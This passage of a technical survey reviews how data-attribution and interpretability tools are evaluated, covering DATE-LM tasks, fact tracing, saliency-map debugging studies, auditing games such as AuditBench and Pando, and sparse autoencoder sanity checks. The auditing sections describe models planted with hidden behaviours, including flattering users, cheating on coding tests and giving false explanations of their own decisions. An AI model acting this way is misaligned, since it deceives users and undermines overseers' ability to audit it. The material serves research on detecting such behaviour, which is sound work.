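| Gradient cosine | 50.26 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |

The pretraining results are for a model that had already trained for 30,000 steps. All the methods beat random selection by about 0.4 points, while repeating a run with another seed changed the average by at most about 0.1. Some of this gain may come from tuning. Jiao and colleagues add random noise to the scores to make the selection more varied, and they report each method at the best of four noise levels. Some other levels did worse than random selection.

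The best pretraining result, 50.63, came from a classifier that rates how educational a passage is and doesn't use the model. It added about 7% to the compute needed for training, while gradient cosine multiplied the total by 11. In fine-tuning, both gradient cosine and LESS scored below the random average on all three targets. The best results on MMLU (62.4) and BBH (66.9) came from a variant of hidden-state similarity that averages over the whole text.

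These results don't show that the gradient methods estimate influence badly. Jiao and colleagues also selected pretraining passages by training the model for one step on a single passage and measuring how its performance on LAMBADA changed. This method scored 50.36, only 0.1 above gradient cosine and below the classifier. Even accurate estimates of influence on LAMBADA may therefore help little in choosing data for seven other tests.

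### Filtering unsafe examples

For the second job, Jiao and colleagues hide fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. In one, a user asks how to convince people that a genocide never happened, and the answer explains how. The reference set contains 10 or 30 other unsafe examples. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve. A harder version adds about 70 to 120 polite refusals of harmful requests, which a good filter should keep. The baselines include WildGuard, a language model trained to recognize unsafe content.

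| Method, with Llama 3.1 8B | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |

Refusals share their topics and much of their wording with unsafe examples, and the attribution methods often ranked refusals among the most unsafe data. WildGuard, which judges the content itself, rarely made this mistake. Scores also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. With the smaller Llama model, gradient cosine scored perfectly on one set of unsafe examples but only 0.259 on another.

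The choice of reference examples matters even more. Jiao and colleagues used unsafe answers that come with the datasets. When they instead used unsafe answers written by a 1-billion-parameter model, LESS's score on one dataset fell from 0.724 to 0.006, about the same as random scores would get. Someone investigating why a model gave a harmful answer would naturally start from that answer, so the main results may be too optimistic for this use.

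Jiao and colleagues also tested four methods by removing the 30 examples each one ranked as most unsafe and retraining the models. Removing the examples LESS chose led to the smallest share of seriously harmful answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset, even though WildGuard had a higher average detection score. LESS may have found the unsafe examples that did the most damage.

However, one result suggests that chance played a large part. Hidden-state similarity ranked the unsafe examples from JailbreakBench almost perfectly for the 8B model, but removing the 30 examples it ranked highest raised the share of harmful answers from 60% to 74%. Removing unsafe data shouldn't make a model less safe. The researchers averaged over five rounds of answers, but that doesn't remove the random differences between training runs.

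### Tracing facts

The third job is fact tracing, which means finding the training texts that led the model to make a factual statement. Two common scores are recall@k, usually the share of the correct texts that appear in the top k results, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR). MRR is the average, across questions, of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct text. If that text ranks first for one question, second for another and fourth for a third, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58.

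In FTRACE, a 2022 benchmark by Akyürek and colleagues, the correct texts for a question are those that state the fact it asks about. They often share names and phrases with the question, so BM25 finds them easily. Jiao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which word overlap is less helpful. They took facts with 20 different answers and consistently changed half of the training examples for each answer, such as by replacing "Italy" with "Canada". One altered example says that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. After training, a model might also say that the Italian confectioner Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The correct texts for this answer are the examples in which "Canada" replaced "Italy", and most of their other words have nothing to do with Ferrero.

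The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. For the last column, the researchers removed each method's top ten examples per answer, retrained the model, and counted how often it still gave the planted false answers. Lower values are better.

| Method | Recall@50, FTRACE | Recall@50, altered facts | False answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.866 | 0.313 | 0.273 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.370 | 0.625 | 0.202 |
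| Gradient cosine | 0.257 | 0.626 | 0.010 |
| LESS | 0.036 | 0.491 | 0.230 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.013 | 0.226 | 0.325 |

BM25 fell from first place to fourth when the benchmark changed. The recall values in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because each replacement has about 60 altered examples on average, more than a top 50 can hold. For this model, gradient cosine and hidden-state similarity are nearly tied on the altered facts, and the dot product does worse than BM25, although Jiao and colleagues write that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines there.

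The tied methods gave different results when the model was retrained without the examples they chose. Removing the examples chosen by gradient cosine almost eliminated the false answers, while removing those chosen by hidden-state similarity left about a fifth of them. The test used only questions that the original model had answered falsely five times out of five, so some of the false answers would probably have disappeared after any retraining. Retraining without a random set of examples would have shown how many.

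Jiao and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every task, that simple baselines can match or beat attribution methods, and that results depend on how the evaluator designs the task. Gradient cosine fairly consistently beats the gradient dot product on filtering and fact tracing.

### Training briefly on the retrieved texts

A text can state a fact without being the reason the model knows it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tail-patch test to measure influence more directly without retraining the model from scratch. For each question, the evaluator takes the ten texts that a method ranks highest, trains a fresh copy of the finished model for one step on each text, and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The score is the average change over texts and questions.

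The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages and tested it on 5,415 facts. Their own method, TrackStar, is a form of influence function that divides out gradient lengths. They compared the tail-patch results with how well each method found passages that entail the fact, meaning the fact follows from the passage. A second language model judged entailment, and a manual check found it wrong in about 12% of cases.

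| Method | MRR for entailing passages | Rise in answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 1.95 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 0.04 |

BM25 was twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that entail the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability two and a half times as much. In a smaller search among Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences annotated as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

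The tail-patch test is itself biased towards methods that use the same gradients as its training step, over methods that compare texts, because a small step of ordinary gradient descent raises the log-probability of the answer roughly in proportion to the gradient dot product. It is therefore odd that the dot product itself did so badly. Chang and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that dividing gradients by their lengths raises tail-patch scores, and suggest that this reduces noise.

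The test also measures the effect of training on a text once more, which can differ greatly from the effect of leaving it out of training altogether. If a model learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, training it on one more text containing this fact will change almost nothing, even if it originally learned the fact from such texts.

Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, checked the tail-patch test against retraining on GPT-2 small. Across methods and settings, tail-patch scores rose roughly in line with LDS. Hidden-state similarity was the main exception, perhaps because it doesn't look for texts that produce useful gradient steps. They then used the test on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, for which they couldn't measure LDS. They trained on all the top texts together in one step and chose the step size by hand, so their scores aren't comparable with those of Chang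 and colleagues.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

Retraining also shows that the texts that state a fact are not always the ones that teach it to a model. On FTRACE, BM25 ranked the texts listed as correct higher than TRAK did, with an MRR of 0.77 against 0.42. Park and colleagues then removed the texts that each method had found for 50 facts and retrained a small language model. Accuracy on those facts fell by 34% without TRAK's texts, but by only 10% without BM25's. Removing the texts that FTRACE lists as correct lowered it by 12%. Similarly, Jiao and colleagues found that removing the top texts from LESS damaged a model's knowledge of the FTRACE facts more than removing those from BM25, although LESS had found very few of the listed texts.

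A model can learn a fact without training on a direct statement of it. Park and colleagues suggest that it may combine two texts, as in the example of Marie's country, or learn a language pattern. For example, a text that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" could help a model call a person from Korea "Korean".

Chang and colleagues found similar cases among TrackStar's top passages. A passage saying that a Dutch poet was born in Amsterdam supports a guess that the poet's native language was Dutch. For a question about where an Ethiopian named Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about someone else named Alemayehu, so the model may have guessed the place from the first name.

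However, not every strange result reveals a hidden cause. For the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, TrackStar's top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and films, which Chang and colleagues call noise. Their results also suggest that the gap between influence and entailment may narrow, since TrackStar's passages entailed the facts more often for larger models and for models that had trained longer.

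Whether a text that states the fact is the right answer depends on the user's goal. A user who wants to check a claim, or credit a source for it, needs a text that supports it, and a search engine may be the best tool for finding one. But if the goal is to make the model forget the claim, the user needs the texts the model learned it from.

### Invented facts

Researchers can bring the two meanings closer together by inventing facts that a model can't have learned elsewhere. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on made-up functions that each return one fixed value. Only the texts about a function can teach its value, so a method that misses them all has made a mistake. The researchers changed one property of the dataset at a time, because earlier fact-tracing benchmarks differed in several ways at once and led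 to conflicting conclusions about BM25.

TRAK found about 90% of the correct texts when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. Some decline is reasonable for a method that estimates the effect of removing a single text, as with duplicate photographs. But TRAK also failed almost completely when the training data included texts worded like the question but about a different function. BM25 did well throughout, because the function names are unique.

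Yu and colleagues traced many of the failures to how the methods combine scores within a text. Only a few tokens (words or parts of words) contain the relevant fact, and averaging over the whole text drowns them out. The usual loss also gives these tokens little weight once the model has learned them. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p/(1 − p)))

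At p = 0.99, the gradient on the left is a hundredth as long as the one on the right. In one test, the ordinary gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01. Using only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each text raised recall to 0.30, using the gradient on the right raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Poor results in fact tracing can therefore come from correctable faults in a method, not just from the difference between stating a fact and teaching it.

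*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) adds "anti-documents" to a collection of invented encyclopedia articles to make word overlap less useful. An anti-document keeps an article's topic, style and much of its wording but removes or changes the facts needed to answer the questions. A ranking model trained to tell articles from anti-documents put a correct text in the top ten for 52.2% of answers on average, compared with 37.3% for the strongest of 11 text-search baselines. This is good evidence that the ranking model recognizes text that supports an answer, but it doesn't show which text the answering model learned from, because paraphrases of the right article also count as correct.

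*Bergson* (June 2026), a software library by Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, includes a synthetic set of facts and a test of how well a method retrieves the texts that entail them, scored by MRR and recall. They describe the test as a proxy for use with models that are too large to retrain many times. Given the results on FTRACE, it is a risky proxy for influence unless the model can learn the facts only from the listed texts.

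### Is usefulness enough?

Jiao and colleagues defend task scores, arguing that retraining tests take too much compute for large models and don't show whether a method helps with any particular application. Park and colleagues accept that tasks can be a useful proxy but doubt that the scores carry over from one task to another.

The results from *DATE-LM* mostly support Park and colleagues on this point. Adding about a hundred refusals lowered one method's score from 0.989 to 0.585, and BM25 fell from first place to fourth on a different set of facts. One such score therefore doesn't show that a method estimates influence better than others.

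But this sensitivity matters less to a developer with a specific task. If their data contains refusals, they need a filter that can handle refusals, whether or not it works by estimating influence. Choosing a method by its LDS could even mislead them. Hidden-state similarity had an LDS close to zero for GPT-2 small, but it was the best of the methods based on the trained model at filtering unsafe data for Llama 3.1 8B. For this developer, the comparison with simple baselines is the most important part of the evaluation, and it may show that they don't need an attribution method.

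Some tasks require an accurate estimate of influence, and for these the two arguments largely lead to the same conclusion. Quirke and colleagues wanted to find the parts of a training set that taught a model hazardous biology. They removed the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and retrained the model. Its loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing random tokens. This result is useful in itself and also measures a causal effect. But random removal is a weak baseline, and a simple filter for biological terms might have worked just as well.

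## Finding faults and hidden behaviours with the help of explanations

People often use explanations to debug models. Researchers can test whether explanations help with this by giving an investigator a model with a known fault to find. The investigators in early tests were people looking at saliency maps, while in most recent tests they are language models that can question another model and read its internal activations. The evaluator needs to know how much better the investigator does with the explanations than without them.

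### Rating faulty dog classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason. The table shows the median ratings for three of the five conditions.

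| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The other two conditions were a model whose top layer had random weights and a model tested on breeds it had never been trained on. Participants rejected both of these and the model trained with wrong labels, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The maps could hardly have helped them detect the wrong labels, since a separate experiment found that maps of mislabelled training images looked much like those from a model trained with the correct labels (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99).

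The maps were more useful for the model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that its maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model. A map can therefore contain evidence of a fault without leading people to reject the model.

Every participant saw maps, so the study couldn't measure what the maps added. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that many people can tell when a dog is mislabelled. People might rely more on explanations when they can't judge the predictions themselves.

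### Known and unknown cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the missing comparison in a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told one group that the dog classifier might rely on a spurious cue and told the other nothing. They tested three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, influential training images and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. In the control condition, participants saw only the predictions.

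| Shown with the predictions | Not told: normal model | Not told: faulty model | Told: normal model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These are again median ratings from 1 to 5. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants rejected the faulty model only when they knew about the possible cue and saw TCAV explanations. The explanations look slightly better when compared with the control. Without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two equally. Influential images seem to have made participants more sceptical of both models without helping them tell the two apart. But a rating of 3 is neither a recommendation nor a rejection, so a company could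 easily have sold the faulty model.

Experiments without participants suggest why the task is hard. The researchers trained networks to rely on a small text tag in an image, such as a hospital's initials on an X-ray, and confirmed that adding the tag changed the predictions. Saliency maps of tagged images usually highlighted the tag, but they also tended to highlight it for normal networks that ignored it, so someone could wrongly conclude that a normal network relied on the tag. When the cue was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even for people who knew what to look for.

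The researchers advise users to explain an image that contains the suspected cue, for the class they think it is linked to. This only helps users check for faults they already suspect. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) similarly criticises studies that show people only examples containing the fault, since in practice somebody has to find those examples first.

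*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It too compares explanations from models with and without a spurious cue, but someone inspecting a single model usually has no clean version to compare it with.

### The auditing game

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a language model and ask an investigator to find it. As with planted features in image and text classifiers, they know the correct answer. They measure the value of a tool by running the investigation with and without it:

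improvement = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

The result depends on what the investigator can do without the tool. Suppose ten models recommend restaurants, each following a different hidden rule, such as avoiding places that serve fish. An investigator tries to work out the rules under four conditions:

| Available information | Rules found |
|---|---|
| Ten recommendations from each model | 3 of 10 |
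| Recommendations and an internal tool | 8 of 10 |
| Recommendations and the model's answer to "Why did you choose this one?" | 8 of 10 |
| All of these | 8 of 10 |

If the evaluator ran only the first two conditions, the tool would seem to find five extra rules. The other two conditions show that it adds nothing for an investigator who can ask the models. But if the models gave false reasons, the investigator might find only two rules by asking, and the tool would be valuable.

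Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder, and prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc is the best possible accuracy in predicting the model's decision Y on a new input X. D is the set of decisions the investigator has already seen, V is the model's own explanation and W is the tool's output. I is the mutual information, which measures how much information W adds about Y beyond D, V and X. If W adds none, the improvement is zero. If it adds 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the improvement is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The lower limit of zero holds only for an ideal investigator, who can ignore a useless tool, whereas a real investigator may do worse with it.

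### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or opposing AI regulation. Each behaviour appears in four models that were trained differently. Asking a model about its behaviour rarely reveals it.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

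With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using the model's internals. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the responses. When the investigator had to use the same prompting techniques without the helper, it did no better than with chat alone.

The five internal tools were less successful:

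- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a few active features
- the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words
- an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations
- two kinds of steering, which change the activations to alter the model's responses.

These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the four groups of models. They made little difference on another group and lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the remaining two. One kind of steering, meant to make the model more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%. None of the five tools scores the causes of an output, so the benchmark provides little evidence about gradients and other attribution methods.

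The results for a model that opposed AI regulation show why an interpretability tool should be compared with more than chat alone. The investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools. An auditor would therefore have done better with either of those prompting tools, which don't need access to the model's internals.

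### Good tools and weak investigators

A tool can produce useful evidence without improving the investigation, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that the investigator may not use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered one prompting technique, the investigator never tried it. Another reason is that the investigator may misunderstand the evidence. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

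A tool can also distract the investigator. In one condition, the investigator received summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had held with the model. It then detected the model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it detected the model's strong concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone.

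A small improvement may therefore be due to the tool, the way its output is presented or the investigator. Evaluators can separate these causes by also checking whether the raw output contains relevant evidence, as Sheshadri and colleagues did while developing their tools. They suggest that more capable investigators may narrow the gap between the evidence a tool provides and what investigators find with it. However, better investigators may also find more without the tool, so it would add less.

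### When the model's explanation is missing or false

The benchmark by Zhong and colleagues tests whether asking a model for its reasons can replace an interpretability tool. It has 720 small language models that make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a policy. Every input has ten named fields, such as a car's colour, but each model's hidden rule uses only one to four. When asked for a reason, a third of the models describe their true rule and a third describe a false rule that uses other fields. The remaining third were not trained to give reasons.

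The investigator sees ten decisions and, in most conditions, one extra source of information. One language model writes down the likely rule, and another uses it to predict the studied model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Extra information | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
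|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | **81.8** | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | **79.7** | 79.4 | **78.7** |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

RelP is a gradient-like method that uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. It helped in all three groups, but asking the model worked even better when the explanations were true. The investigator was slightly less accurate with false explanations than with no extra information.

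RelP's advantage was clearer in identifying which fields the rule used. For models without explanation training, the F1 score for this rose from 61.6 to 78.4. Accuracy rose less because the investigator also had to work out exact thresholds and how the fields combined.

An analysis of the scores suggests that gradient methods such as RelP helped because they indicated what the model did with the input, while the logit lens mostly described the input itself. Whether a field was part of the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but only about 2% for the logit lens. Which field it was accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores.

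Even these gains need to be compared with a stronger baseline. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that was designed for decision-tree rules and used only the ten decisions. It reached 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups, about as good as the gradient and, for models with false explanations, almost as good as RelP. Investigators may therefore be able to get some of the improvement from attribution by making better use of the examples. The program was worse than RelP at identifying the relevant fields, though, with an F1 of 68.0 for models without explanation training.

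### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Training a model on a narrow topic can leave traces that a naturally occurring behaviour might not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 specially trained models with their original versions. The differences in activations revealed the topic of the training even on the first few words of unrelated web pages. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking produced differences that translated into words such as "culinary". An investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one who could only chat with the models. A tool that does well at finding planted behaviours may therefore be detecting traces of the training used to plant them.

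The traces also depend on how the behaviour was planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, by several methods. They adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often whatever the method. Activation oracles still identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model. The ranking of training methods by ease of auditing also changed with the behaviour and the tool. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers call for tests on larger ones.

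AuditBench also varied the training, and the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, where 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone. A ranking of tools based on one way of planting behaviours may therefore not hold for another, and nobody knows which way best represents behaviours that arise by accident.

Planting a hidden rule in a model can also make it worse at conversation. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models that had no explanation training. Their general chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and one model shown in the paper gave no reason when asked for one. A model with the same rule but undamaged chat ability might have given useful clues, so the benchmark may overstate the advantage of internal tools over simply asking the model.

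Wang and colleagues retrained these models on the same rules with a method that did less damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most of their knowledge and chat quality. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage from planting the rules can make tools look worse as well as better.

The researchers also planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in 163 medical models. An investigator without internal tools found the bias more easily when the models mentioned it more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Internal tools helped with the racial bias, but steering made the investigator worse at finding the age bias.

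### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by studying mistakes and oddities that models already produce, mostly in response to prompts from real conversations. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B, explaining a program that contained the function randomNum(max, min), wrongly described randomNum(10, 2) as giving numbers from 2 to 9. The true range is 2 to 11. The parameter names apparently caused the mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 responses but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b".

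Experiments like this provide the correct answers for the test. In the test, an investigator reads the conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimates the probability that the change would make the behaviour at least 30 percentage points more or less common. The researchers had already measured the actual effect by running the changed prompt. They compared three tools that examine the model's internals with reading the conversation alone. One was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

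| Investigator's information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The scores are AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma. None of the tools helped any of the three investigators, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. They also didn't help on a second model, Qwen3-8B. Weak investigators probably don't explain this, since all three were highly capable models and the researchers tried many prompts and settings.

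The outputs often mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. Among 479 changes that affected the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions clearly stated the cause for only three. The descriptions could also be misleading. Gemma once looked up the streaming channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned, because the name was a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the investigator wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

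Karvonen and colleagues think the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games because a planted behaviour often shows up as an idea that has no place in the conversation, such as a secret word, and an investigator only has to notice it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, among many other details that could have caused the behaviour.

Supporters of these tools often argue that they are most useful for suggesting explanations that nobody has thought of. Karvonen and colleagues tested this claim on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. The researchers gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour, without the cause or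 any tool output. In every case, the correct cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. These cases therefore don't show that the tool was needed to come up with the explanations, though it may still help to decide which guess is right.

The main test also has limits. Anyone who can run the model can try the changed prompt, so in practice nobody needs to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues see the test as a stand-in for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. They excluded steering and activation patching because intervening in the model comes close to running the experiment itself. They also didn't test gradient attribution, the only kind of internal tool that consistently helped in *Pando*, so it is still unclear whether this method would help explain behaviours that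 nobody planted.

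## Testing sparse autoencoders against random baselines, known features and tasks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave investigators little help in most of the audits described above, possibly because the features SAEs find don't match anything the model uses. Researchers have tested this using sanity checks based on random weights, synthetic data whose true features are known, and practical tasks such as editing a model's answers.

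### How an SAE works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so an attribution score for it is hard to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and only a few are active at a time. An SAE tries to find these directions by rewriting each activation vector x as a sum:

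x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The encoder computes the strengths z, most of which are zero, and the decoder holds the directions d. Training reduces reconstruction error while keeping few features active. Suppose an SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could write the activation (1.2, 1.6) as 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. Sparsity favours the third direction alone, but the model itself may represent two concepts here.

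If the features correspond to concepts, such as praise for a film, an attribution method can score them instead of neurons, and a person can understand the result. The quality of the explanation then depends on both the features and the scores. Most evaluations of SAEs test the features.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomization test for saliency maps to SAEs. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. In most copies, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced.

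They then measured automated interpretability. A second language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of it. The model then uses only this description to judge whether the highlighted words in other texts activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The measure still detected some differences. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced every word's embedding (the numbers that represent it at the input) with new random numbers each time the word appeared, and the gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models.

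A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on the word "Paris", and "the word Paris" is a correct description of it. The high score is accurate, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything.

To detect this, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activity over different words. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 1.39. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if features there were more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't show the same rise. The SAE features from trained and random models were therefore different in kind, but the interpretability scores didn't reflect this difference.

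A linear example suggests why random layers leave so much structure intact. If x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same few features active. Real layers are not linear, and in toy experiments random networks sometimes made their inputs look even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models. They also stress that SAEs may still find more in trained models than in random ones.

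### Recovering known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) builds the known answer into the data rather than into a network. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct average number of active features. They then measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. They also measured recovery, which compares each true direction with the closest one in the SAE by cosine similarity.

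When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance. Yet one of them, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for every data point, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

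They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Part of this gap arises because recovery weights every feature equally, while explained variance gives more weight to common ones. In this dataset, the most common 8% of features account for just over half of all activity, so an SAE that found only these could explain much of the variance.

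That can't explain the result for equally common features, which occurs because an SAE can reconstruct the data without the right directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given data point typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the best multiple of that direction removes about 12% of the point's squared length. Repeating this 20 times would leave roughly a tenth, even though none of the directions is a true feature. An SAE must select its directions all at once, so it does worse than this, but good reconstruction is still weak evidence that it has found the right features.

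The synthetic features were independent of each other, unlike concepts in language. On another synthetic dataset with correlated features, TopK again did best. On real activations, however, the gap between the partly random and fully trained versions was about the same for TopK as for other designs.

### SAEs with partly random weights

For the second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used activations from a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, and randomized part of the SAE instead of the model. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

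- With a *frozen decoder*, the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when to use each one and how strongly.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- With a *frozen encoder*, each feature responds to a random combination of activations. The SAE learns only the threshold for responding and the direction to add.

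The table gives results for BatchTopK. Probing is the accuracy of predicting a concept, such as a text's language, from the single most useful feature, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing tests whether transferring feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. The editing score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving the language.

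| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

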